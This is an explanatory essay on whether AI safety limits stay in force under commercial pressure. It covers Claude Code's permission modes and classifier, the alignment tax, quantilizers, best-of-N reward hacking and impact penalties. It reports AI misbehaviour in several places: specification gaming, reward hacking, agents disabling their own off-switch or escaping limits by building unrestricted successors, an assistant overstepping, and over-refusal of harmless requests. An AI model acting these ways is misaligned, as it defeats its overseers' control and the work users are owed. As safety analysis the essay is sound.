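# Whether Capability Limits Hold When Developers Are Tempted to Remove Them

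## Capability limits, what they cost and what it means for one to hold

A capability limit is a safety measure that prevents an AI system from doing something it could otherwise do, or from doing it as well. Some limits make a system search less hard for the best available action. Others keep it away from actions with large effects, make it refuse whole topics, or make it wait for a person's permission. Each limit makes the system slower, lowers the quality of its work or loses its owner money, so the people who can remove it usually have a reason to do so. How much a limit protects anyone therefore depends on both how well it works and whether it stays on.

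### An assistant that has to ask

Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. A wrong command can delete work or send a password to a stranger, so Anthropic at first had Claude Code ask for approval before every file write and command. Anthropic wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this default was safe but meant users could not start a large task and walk away.

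An owner who finds this slow can stop reading the requests. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That is weak evidence of careless approval, since most requests are probably for harmless commands and a careful reviewer might approve nearly as many. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through each coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Real users may do somewhat better, because they are working on their own projects and have more to lose.

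Users can also turn off permission prompts for some commands by approving them in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that do this, many of them broad enough to let almost anything run. Since August, Anthropic has by default started new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in a mode where a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions in the user's place and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

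### Dials and removal

Most limits have a dial, a number or setting that controls how strict the limit is. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes the dial in Claude Code, which is a choice of modes. The strictest everyday mode asks for approval before most edits, commands and network use. A looser one allows file edits inside the working folder without asking, a third lets the classifier decide, and the loosest skips nearly all requests for approval. In more theoretical designs the dial is a number, such as *q* in a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction *q* of the actions a trusted source would produce.

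Removal means loosening a limit, switching it off, or replacing the system with one that lacks it. Which of these someone can do depends on whether they are a frontier company, which trains the most capable general models; an outside developer, who builds on a model someone else trained; or a user.

| | Loosen the dial | Switch the limit off | Replace the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | Ships a laxer default, or retrains the model to refuse less | Drops the check from the product | Releases a new model without the limit |
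| Outside developer | Changes default behaviour within the company's bounds | Leaves an optional check out of its own product | Moves to another company's model |
| User | Approves some kinds of action in advance | Picks the mode that skips approval | Moves to another product |

Each of these powers is limited by the one above it. Under Anthropic's published guidelines for its Claude models, outside developers may adjust the model's default behaviour as far as the company's usage policies allow, and users may adjust it as far as the developer allows. This arrangement works only while the company itself runs the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot control later changes, and a developer with modest means can remove a limit through further training. A product's owner can also avoid any of its settings by switching to another product.

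Calling a change a removal does not imply that the result is more dangerous. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands that testers mostly approved, so the change of default probably made things safer for the typical user. It may have made them less safe for a careful user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the assistant overstepped, and acknowledges that anyone who reviewed each action attentively would arguably be worse off after switching.

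### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by choosing a safer version of a system over a less safe one. Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, divided it into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss in how well the system does some task. A development tax is the effort and money spent on making the system safer, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one safe enough to release. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already sorted the ways a safe system can fall behind into performance, cost and date, and observed that which matters most depends on the kind of contest. If the first system past some threshold wins everything, a project whose system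 is twice as capable as its rival's at half the price still loses if it finishes 100 days after the rival.

Leike's own figures come from the early days of chatbots. He roughly guesses that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The process took about nine months, and reusing data and code later cut it to three. Companies still accept delays for safety. In 2026 OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume under new security controls, and some needed changes first. In November Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training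 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing the safer model needs, at the time of use, to match the less safe model's score. If it needs *T*% more, the tax is *T*%, which converts easily into money. A simple way to use the extra computing is best-of-*n*, which means running the model *n* times on a task and keeping the best answer. When every task needs best-of-2, computing doubles and the tax is 100%.

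Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks. He mistakenly put the tax at 40%, but it is 30%. If 100 tasks used to take one unit of compute each, 90 of them still do and the other ten now take four units each, which brings the total from 100 units to 130. The 40% figure counts all 40 units spent on those ten tasks without subtracting the ten units they would have taken anyway. In general, if a share *f* of tasks needs best-of-*n*, the tax is *f* × (*n* − 1).

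The measure works only if more computing can restore the lost performance, and under a capability limit it may not. If a model reliably refuses a topic, running it a thousand times yields a thousand refusals, so no finite *T* describes the loss.

Recent measurements show that the performance a model loses in safety training depends on the method. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three standard collections of safe answers. Its average safety score rose from 38% to at least 98%, but its average accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the collection. They suspected that accuracy fell because other models had written the answers, which pulled this model away from its own patterns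 of reasoning. When the model rephrased the answers before being trained on them, its accuracy after training was between 42.3% and 48.7%.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) got the tax close to zero. The paper defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score rises. At each training step, its method computes one change that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. Where the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 65.5 to 64.8 on the paper's general tests, and a 14-billion-parameter model went from 73.4 to 73.8.

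Their refusal tests were less encouraging. The same 7-billion-parameter model refused 48% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 5% before safety training. Further training on harmless requests reduced this to 22% but made the model a few points less safe. The loss of mathematical ability in such experiments is a side effect that better engineering can reduce. Refused requests and time spent waiting for approval are much closer to direct effects of the limit itself. For the same reason, Leike's observation that the tax can be negative has limited relevance here. Human raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, but that training made the model more helpful, whereas a capability limit by definition takes something away.

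*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety measure if it sacrifices little capability and is easy to put in place. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer as willing to give up a limited amount of usefulness for safety, with every measure using up some of that amount. This model fits a developer that weighs the safety gained against what it gives up, but fits badly when a company acts to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff. The company may then choose whatever measures satisfy them, even if those measures are ineffective.

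### Why there is always a dial

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that every safety method for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, involves a trade-off. He wanted researchers to stop rejecting proposals merely because they contained a dial between "safer" and "more capable". He disliked the dials too. Some owners will always be ambitious, competitive or desperate, such as a parent whose child is dying of cancer or a firm about to go bust, and he expected some of them to choose the less safe end.

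Byrnes gave four examples:

- **Testing.** Some testing before release makes a system more capable, because its makers learn how it works. Past that point, each further month of testing takes staff and computing away from building the next system.
- **Humans in the loop.** A system that may carry out plans no human has checked, or could understand, gets things done faster and less safely.
- **Resources.** Unfiltered internet access, money and extra computers make a system more useful, and also make a failure harder to reverse.
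- **Norms and laws.** A system that interprets rules very cautiously does less harm, but it also passes up some actions that would have been very good.

These four examples cannot prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, but they carry more weight than a list of examples normally would because they don't depend on a particular proposal. Anyone who builds a powerful system has to decide how long to test it, how closely to supervise it, what to give it access to and how strictly it should follow rules. The trade-off would disappear only if more caution were worthless, either because everyone was already certain that the system was safe or because no check could catch what was wrong with it. The first is hard to imagine for a new and powerful technology. In the second case, the cautious choice is to hold the system back altogether, which is another dial and means giving up a lot. The argument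 does not establish that caution requires a large sacrifice on every dial, and Byrnes did not claim that it does.

If having a dial cannot disqualify a proposal, another test is needed. Byrnes would discard a proposal if its alignment tax is infinite and the safe system is also too weak to do safety research beyond human ability, so that it could not help to build a better successor. The tax is infinite if an unsafe system could think up and carry out plans that the safe one could not manage even with extra time, money and computing. If the tax is finite, a lower one is better.

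A total ban on one dangerous topic easily passes this test, because the system can't work on that topic at all but keeps its other abilities. A rule that a human must understand every plan before the system acts is a harder case, because it excludes every plan too complicated for people to follow, and some useful safety research may need such plans.

Leike's arithmetic helps explain why the second part of the test is about research. If the computing for automated safety work costs 1% as much as developing a new AI system, a 1,000% tax on that work raises its cost to 11% of the development cost, which a developer could afford. But in a market for chatbots, Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers can switch to a less restricted rival.

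### What it takes for a limit to hold

A limit is stable if it stays in force at its intended strictness because the people who might remove it do not want to, cannot, or would be caught and stopped. Any one of these reasons can be enough, but most real limits depend on more than one.

Owners stop wanting to remove a limit when it has few drawbacks for them or when they see that it protects them. When Anthropic made the classifier the default, it stopped charging users on the affected plans for the extra computing the checks use. Byrnes also counted on self-interest, since nobody wants to lose control of their own AI.

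A limit can be protected by taking away people's ability to change it. Anthropic lets administrators disable the mode in which Claude Code skips approval requests, so that an employee who is tired of the requests cannot turn them off. The employee can still use a different assistant, and the setting does not restrict the administrator.

Detecting and sanctioning violations requires someone who can see where the limit is set and act on it. Byrnes left this part of his scheme blank for governance specialists to fill in, though he later added, prompted by Koen Holtman, that it would help if outsiders could audit the settings. Outsiders often cannot do so. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article about Anthropic's training delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins.

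The words "at its intended strictness" matter because a limit can fail without being removed. The testers who approved dangerous commands had not loosened or switched off the limit, and the requests still appeared on their screens, but most of the protection was gone.

### Counting removals

The removal rate is the share of systems in use, or of occasions of use, in which someone has removed the limit. It can't be interpreted without knowing which of these it counts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some time either skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips the checks. These figures are compatible because the first includes anyone who has done either thing even once, while the second depends on how people usually work. The first also counts clicks on "don't ask again",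 which the second does not. Even if both counted the same act, they could differ widely. If ten people run ten sessions each and six of the people skip the checks in one session each, the removal rate is 60% by user and 6% by session.

A rate also needs a date and a named actor. In mid-2026, the share of users with their own rules for approving commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. After the default changed in August, a session could run without routine approval requests even if its user had not changed any settings.

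A list of known removals isn't enough to calculate how often limits are removed. Twenty documented cases are compatible with a rate of 100%, if only twenty systems ever had the limit, and with a rate of 0.02%, if 100,000 did. The list could also make removal look either more or less common than it is. Journalists report the company that drops a safeguard but seldom the thousands of owners who leave one alone, which makes removal look common. But owners who secretly turn off a limit have good reason not to disclose it, so those cases are missing from the list.

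## Quantilizers and the price of a stricter setting

The quantilizer is a convenient first case for working out what is lost by imposing a limit, because it has a single setting, the number *q*, and short calculations give the most harm that each value permits. Jessica Taylor designed it for systems whose stated goal leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score, would cause the crash if that were the most profitable plan. A quantilizer would be unlikely to, provided that human traders almost never cause crashes deliberately and that *q* is not too small.

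### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer makes a decision in four steps:

1. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, usually a person, would take each possible action.
2. It ranks the actions by how well it expects each of them to serve the stated goal.
3. Starting at the top of the ranking, it keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to *q*, and discards the rest.
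4. It picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose a trader does one of four things each day. The table ranks them from most to least profitable and shows how often a quantilizer would choose each.

| Action | Trader | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread a false rumour and profit from the panic | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
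| Buy shares in an undervalued company | 9.9% | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| Buy an index fund | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Do nothing | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At *q* = 0.1, the rumour and the undervalued shares together fill the top tenth of the trader's behaviour. At *q* = 0.001, the rumour alone fills the top thousandth. The quantilizer copies the trader when *q* = 1, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to things the trader might do. A larger *q* is therefore a stricter setting.

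### The bound on harm

Write *D(a)* for the probability of an action *a* in the base distribution and *Q(a)* for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops some actions altogether. It scales up the ones it keeps so that their probabilities add up to one, which means dividing by *q*. An action on the borderline gets something in between. So for every action,

*Q(a)* ≤ *D(a)* / *q*.

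Let *c(a)* be the harm an action does that the stated goal fails to count. The trusted source's expected harm is then *k* = Σ *D(a)* × *c(a)*, and the quantilizer's is Σ *Q(a)* × *c(a)*. Since no *Q(a)* is larger than *D(a)* / *q*, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most *k* / *q*. This limit is ten times the source's expected harm when *q* = 0.1, and a hundred times when *q* = 0.01.

If the rumour does $1 million of damage and the other three actions do none, the trader's expected harm is $1,000 a day. The quantilizer's is $10,000 at *q* = 0.1, $100,000 at *q* = 0.01 and $1 million at *q* = 0.001. These figures equal the bound because the one harmful action is also the most profitable.

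The calculation works even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. An owner only has to estimate *k*, decide how much expected harm to accept, and divide *k* by that amount to get *q*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, derives the same formula for errors in the score. If the score overestimates the trusted source's actions by some amount on average, it overestimates the quantilizer's choices by at most 1/*q* times that amount on average.

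Taylor also proved that no other strategy serves the goal better under the same guarantee. Suppose an agent's expected harm must never exceed ten times that of its source, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. The agent cannot make any action more than ten times as likely as it is under the source, because that one action might cause all the harm. It therefore serves its goal best by acting as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, which raises the highest-ranked actions to ten times their base probability until the total reaches 100%.

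### What the bound takes for granted

A multiple of *k* is reassuring only if *k* is small. *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. An obvious candidate is a model trained to imitate people, but it has probably also learned from people who do harm, so its *k* may be larger than that of the careful person its owner had in mind. And if the model is so accurate that it is almost certain what the person will do, its base distribution contains hardly any better actions to select.

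The bound also treats every hidden effect as a harm. Ordinary actions have hidden benefits too, and a quantilizer can discard the actions that produce them.

Finally, the bound applies to a single decision. An agent that makes ten decisions, each with *q* = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to ten billion times as likely as its source would. If each action causes its own harm and the harms add up, the total is still at most ten times the source's. But some harms come from combinations of actions. Deleting an old backup and overwriting the current copy of a file are each ordinary, yet doing both destroys the data. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

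An owner could apply *q* once to the whole plan, which restores the bound but makes the agent less useful. If the values of the ten actions are independent and normally distributed, choosing each action from its own top tenth gains 17.5 standard deviations in total over copying the source. Choosing the whole plan from the top tenth of plans gains only 5.5. This loss grows with the length of the task, which is a problem for anyone who wants the guarantee for an agent that works alone for a day.

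A quantilizer might also remove its own limit by building a successor without one. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or makes new agents. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer would rarely hand decisions to a maximiser, because doing so would be bizarre under a suitable base distribution. This is the ordinary bound applied to building a maximiser. It gives good protection if the trusted source is an accountant, but much less if the source is a machine-learning engineer, who is more likely to build one.

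### A small visible gain and a large hidden risk

To estimate how much an owner gains by loosening *q*, suppose the values of the source's actions, as measured by the stated goal, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The average value of the top fraction *q*, in standard deviations above the source's own average, is then the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off divided by *q*. The table lists these averages.

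| *q* | Average value of the chosen action | Gain over the row above | Bound on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | *k* |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 10*k* |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.91 | 100*k* |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0.70 | 1,000*k* |

Each further loosening gains less than the one before but permits ten times as much harm. When the setting is tightened instead, the first steps away from maximising lose the least gain. Going from *q* = 0.001 to *q* = 0.01 loses about a fifth of the gain and removes nine-tenths of the permitted harm. The last step, from *q* = 0.1 to plain copying, loses all the remaining gain.

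The harm column gives upper limits on expected harm. If harm is unrelated to how well an action scores, expected harm stays at *k* at every setting, and if harmful actions tend to score badly, it falls below *k*. Expected harm reaches the upper limit only when harm is concentrated in the kept actions, which is most likely when doing harm is a good way to score well, as with the rumour.

An owner would find it hard to tell these cases apart by experience. Suppose the trusted source would cause a disaster once in a million tasks, and the disastrous action happens to score highest. At *q* = 0.001, the quantilizer causes it once in a thousand tasks, so an owner who tries that setting on 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. The improvement in ordinary performance would be obvious after about ten tasks at each setting, so an owner who counts only what they can see would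 keep lowering *q*. *Embedded Agency* describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as the owner turns it, while the risk grows, until a failure that may be sudden.

One way to reduce the temptation would be to take the choice of setting away from the owner. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, uses a quantilizing agent whose designer has to supply the threshold. The paper leaves open when an agent could instead adapt the threshold itself as it interacts with its environment.

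### When copying or maximising is better

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyses the case where hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Carey divides the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the agent can calculate, and an implicit reward, which it cannot. The agent has a set of human demonstrations, and its only information about the implicit reward is that the demonstrations average at least −*k*. A strategy's guarantee is the lowest expected true value it could have given that bound.

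Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on how large the hidden effects can be:

- **Benefits have a maximum but harms do not.** Quantilizing is best. If the implicit reward of an action is never more than *c*, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected explicit reward, minus *k*/*q*, minus *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. When *c* is zero this is Taylor's bound.
- **Harms have a maximum but benefits do not.** Maximising guarantees the highest available explicit reward minus the largest possible harm. Copying guarantees the demonstrators' average explicit reward minus *k*. Whichever of these is higher is the best available guarantee, and no *q* between 0 and 1 improves on it.
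- **Neither has a maximum.** Only copying has any guarantee. Every other strategy, including every quantilizer that departs from the demonstrations, could turn out arbitrarily badly.

Carey's proof for limited harms supports the version of the theorem given here, which is enough for Carey's conclusion. Carey formally states a stronger version, in which no strategy can guarantee more than the lower of the two figures. That cannot be right, because one of the two strategies guarantees the higher figure.

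Quantilizers can do badly when neither effect has a maximum, even though they stay close to human behaviour. Demonstrations can be harmless on average while containing huge harms that are cancelled out by equally huge benefits. A quantilizer changes the proportions of these actions, so it may keep the ones that do the harm and drop the ones that made up for it.

How reassuring the theorems are therefore depends on the task. Quantilizing has the best guarantee in a narrow task, such as playing a game by the rules, where an action can easily be worse than its score suggests but can't be much better. The guarantee disappears for an agent running a company or a research programme, because its actions could have large unforeseen effects, both good and bad.

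Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks, each with a score that a maximiser could exploit.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Score given to the agent | What really counted | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | How far right the car is | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing |
| Hopper: make a simulated robot leg travel | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the run plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
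| Video Pinball | 380 | Points | Points, minus a penalty for keeping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there, where it bounced indefinitely |

The quantilizers ranked the demonstrations by the given score and learned to imitate only the top fraction, *q*. Carey reports results for *q* = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the description of the method gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. The quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks when judged by the intended goal rather than the given score.

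The quantilizers did less well against a plain imitator, which learned from all the demonstrations. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger *q* were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Of the three tasks, the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee only in Video Pinball.

A shortage of data probably explains part of this. The top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations is 38, but the top 1% of 380 is about four, which is very little to learn a game from. Hopper's score was also helpful, since people who leaned forward did tend to travel better. The theory assumes that the agent knows the base distribution exactly, but a real quantilizer has to learn from a sample. Lowering *q* shrinks that sample, a practical drawback that the *k*/*q* formula leaves out.

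### Best-of-*N* sampling as a rough quantilizer

Best-of-*N* sampling, which developers of language models already use, comes close to a quantilizer. The language model generates *N* answers, and a second model, the reward model, scores them to find the best one. The language model's ordinary behaviour is the base distribution. Picking the best of 100 answers is similar to drawing one from the top 1%, so *N* corresponds to 1/*q*.

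The match isn't exact, because the best of 100 answers is in the top 1% only about 63% of the time, but the bound on harm still holds. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the *N* that the model wrote, so choosing the best of *N* makes it at most *N* times as likely as before, and expected harm is at most *N* × *k*. With normally distributed scores, the chosen answer averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for *N* = 10, 2.51 for *N* = 100 and 3.24 for *N* = 1,000. These are slightly below the quantilizer's figures for the same bound, as Taylor's optimality result implies.

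Reward models make mistakes, and a large *N* makes it more likely that the winning answer is one the model has overrated. Suppose the reward model ranks answers correctly, except that the top 1% are worthless answers it overrates. Let the true quality of every other answer equal its rank, from 0 for the worst to 0.99 for the best. The average quality of the winner is then *N*/(*N* + 1) × 0.99^(*N* + 1). It rises from 0.49 with a single answer to 0.81 with ten, then falls to 0.36 with a hundred, because a larger sample is more likely to include a worthless answer, which then wins.

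Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this rise and fall in a language model with 3 billion parameters, using up to 512 answers per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy reached 79.3% at the best *N* but fell to 71.5% at *N* = 512. On the harder problems of MATH-500, it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that are mostly not mathematical, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, methodical but wrong solution first among 1,000 answers. Subtracting a penalty for answers unlike the model's usual ones kept GSM8K accuracy at 81.1% at *N* = 512, though accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell to 11.0%.

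Sampling more answers does not always lower quality. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions the average true quality of best-of-*N* answers rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as *N* grows. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, trace the difference to the highest scores. If wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones, they can come to dominate the highest scores even though their average score is lower, and further sampling then lowers quality.

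How much a larger *N* helps also depends on the model that writes the answers. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), a strong model's accuracy levelled off at a small *N*, while a weaker model's kept rising. The weaker model rarely produced a right answer in a few attempts, so each extra attempt made it more likely that the reward model would have one to choose.

Experiments with robots show a similar pattern. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into movement, and steered them by choosing among 75 scored candidate actions. Without steering, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time. Always taking the highest-scoring candidate raised this to 48.7% in one test condition. A softer rule, which chose at random but favoured high scores, reached 53.0% and also cut safety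 violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. Most of the gain disappeared when the rule was so soft that the scores barely affected the choice.

In all these cases, some restraint benefits the developer. Stopping near the peak gives customers better answers and saves money, because the cost of writing answers grows with *N*. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that even where quality never falls, each additional answer adds less than the one before. A developer who knows where the peak is has no reason to go past it, even if they don't care about safety.

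Finding the peak is the difficult part. Khalaf and colleagues' method needs a one-time set of answers whose true quality is known, for example from a more expensive reward model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a more general result with the same difficulty. It shows that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing an imperfect goal brings about a catastrophe unless the goal contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. If the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, it can instead do better than the status quo. The theorem shows that a suitable combination of goal and constraint exists, but an owner would still have to find it.

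Self-interest also protects only against failures that the developer can see. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem shows up in testing and drives customers away. The harm that quantilizers are meant to contain is by definition missing from the score, and it may also be rare, slow to appear or borne by other people. If visible quality peaks at *N* = 200 but the hidden harm becomes unacceptable at *N* = 20, a developer acting only in its own interest would still choose 200.

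### Whether a useful quantilizer can be safe

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's review of safety methods, discusses quantilizers but does not recommend them. Google DeepMind reasoned that optimising less hard restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including the many situations in which the stated goal is adequate. It expected a significant loss of performance and concluded that the method would probably not be worthwhile. Such limits are attractive partly because finding a way to cheat seems to take more searching than finding the intended solution. If so, there is a range of settings in which the system does its job without cheating.

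The best-of-*N* results support that intuition for choosing among a few hundred answers to a single question. They also show that a moderate limit can improve performance, which makes its alignment tax negative. But DeepMind was concerned with agents that plan and act, and the calculation for ten decisions in a row suggests that its pessimism about them is reasonable. DeepMind's conclusion is a forecast, since the review acknowledges that nearly all the designs it groups with quantilizers are untested in frontier systems. The one exception it mentions trains an agent over short horizons, with an overseer's approval as part of the reward.

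A further objection is that a quantilizer strong enough to be useful is no longer safe, because the mathematics that limits harm also limits success. If the trusted source would find a working plan with probability *p*, the quantilizer finds one with probability at most *p*/*q*. To succeed at least half the time, it needs a *q* no larger than 2*p*, which makes its bound on harm at least *k*/(2*p*). For a plan that a person would find once in a hundred attempts, that is 50*k*. For a plan that a person would find once in a billion attempts, it is 500 million times *k*, which is no protection unless *k* is extraordinarily small.

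So the objection is right about superhuman work but too strong for much else. A quantilizer can safely do what a careful person manages on a good day, but it can't safely design a technology that no one would come up with in many lifetimes. Byrnes's test for a safety method was whether the limited system could still do safety research beyond human ability, and a quantilizer with a human base distribution looks unlikely to pass it.

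Taylor suggested one way round this problem, which MIRI calls targeted impact. The designers require the quantilizer to have a low impact only in a domain they specify. If that works, the system could get more of the benefit of maximising without a matching increase in harm, but the designers have to know in advance where the dangerous effects would occur.

Another way is to improve the behaviour the quantilizer starts from instead of lowering *q*. If an expert would find a plan once in a hundred attempts and a novice once in ten thousand, a quantilizer that starts from the expert's behaviour can find the plan half the time at *q* = 0.02, while one that starts from the novice's needs *q* = 0.0002 to do the same. The bound on expected harm is a hundred times lower with the expert's behaviour, as long as it is no more dangerous than the novice's.

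## Agents that penalise impact, plan for the worst or stay close to human behaviour

A quantilizer keeps its goal but searches less hard for ways to achieve it. Designers can instead change the goal so that the agent prefers cautious actions even when it searches as hard as it can. Such a conservative objective may penalise the agent for changing its surroundings or for departing from a trusted person's behaviour, or it may rate each plan by how it would turn out if things went badly. How tempted an owner is to remove the limit depends on how much work the agent still does at a strict setting, and on whether the amount of lost work shrinks or grows over time.

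### A penalty on side effects

Actions with large side effects tend to change what an agent could do next. Spilling paint gets in the way of every later task that needs a clean floor. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned this observation into a method they call attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals. The agent then loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing:

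*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*. Raising *λ* makes the penalty stricter. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent could avoid shutdown without penalty, because staying on leaves it better able to pursue every goal.

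Turner and colleagues tried the method in five gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves one square at a time. They set *λ* to 0.67 and generated 30 auxiliary goals at random.

| Test | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Penalised agent that learns by trial and error | Penalised agent that plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
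| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The random goals contained no information about crates or people, yet as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. The trial-and-error agent failed Correction because its penalty was calculated only one step ahead. If the agent did nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so the penalty measured little change from disabling it at once.

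A strict setting can stop the agent from working at all. In these tests, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, so the agent can no longer achieve anything on its auxiliary goals. The fraction in the formula then equals 1, and the agent's net reward is 1 − *λ*. It still gains 0.33 by finishing at *λ* = 0.67, but would lose 0.2 at *λ* = 1.2. The agent never reaches its goal when *λ* is above 1, because doing so would lower its total reward.

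Outside a gridworld, "doing nothing" is harder to define, and Naiff and Goel (2023) review the options in *Low-impact agency*. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, it has a reason to reverse its own good work, as in the vase test. Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on, but a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash. Naiff and Goel also note that the penalty applies to the agent's own abilities, so the agent may be able to get around it by building a second, unrestricted agent and letting that one gain power.

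### Lowering λ until the agent is useful

Turner and colleagues suggest that designers can seemingly lower the penalty weight *λ* until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not conservative enough. This works if, as *λ* falls, the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful.

Suppose a delivery earns an agent a reward of 1, minus a penalty of 1 multiplied by *λ*, so the agent makes the delivery whenever *λ* is below 1. A shortcut that breaks a vase adds 0.02 to the reward and 0.1 to the penalty before multiplying, so the agent takes it only when *λ* is below 0.2. If the operator starts *λ* at 1.5 and lowers it in steps of 0.1, the agent begins making deliveries at 0.9 and leaves the vase intact. Starting at zero and working upwards is worse, because the agent breaks the vase before *λ* is high enough to deter it.

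The order can also be reversed. If the shortcut added 0.3 to the reward, the agent would take the shortcut at the first setting where it did the job at all. The Correction test has this structure, because the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, and the best outcome is an unfinished task. An operator who lowered *λ* until the agent finished the task would therefore end up with an agent that disables the switch.

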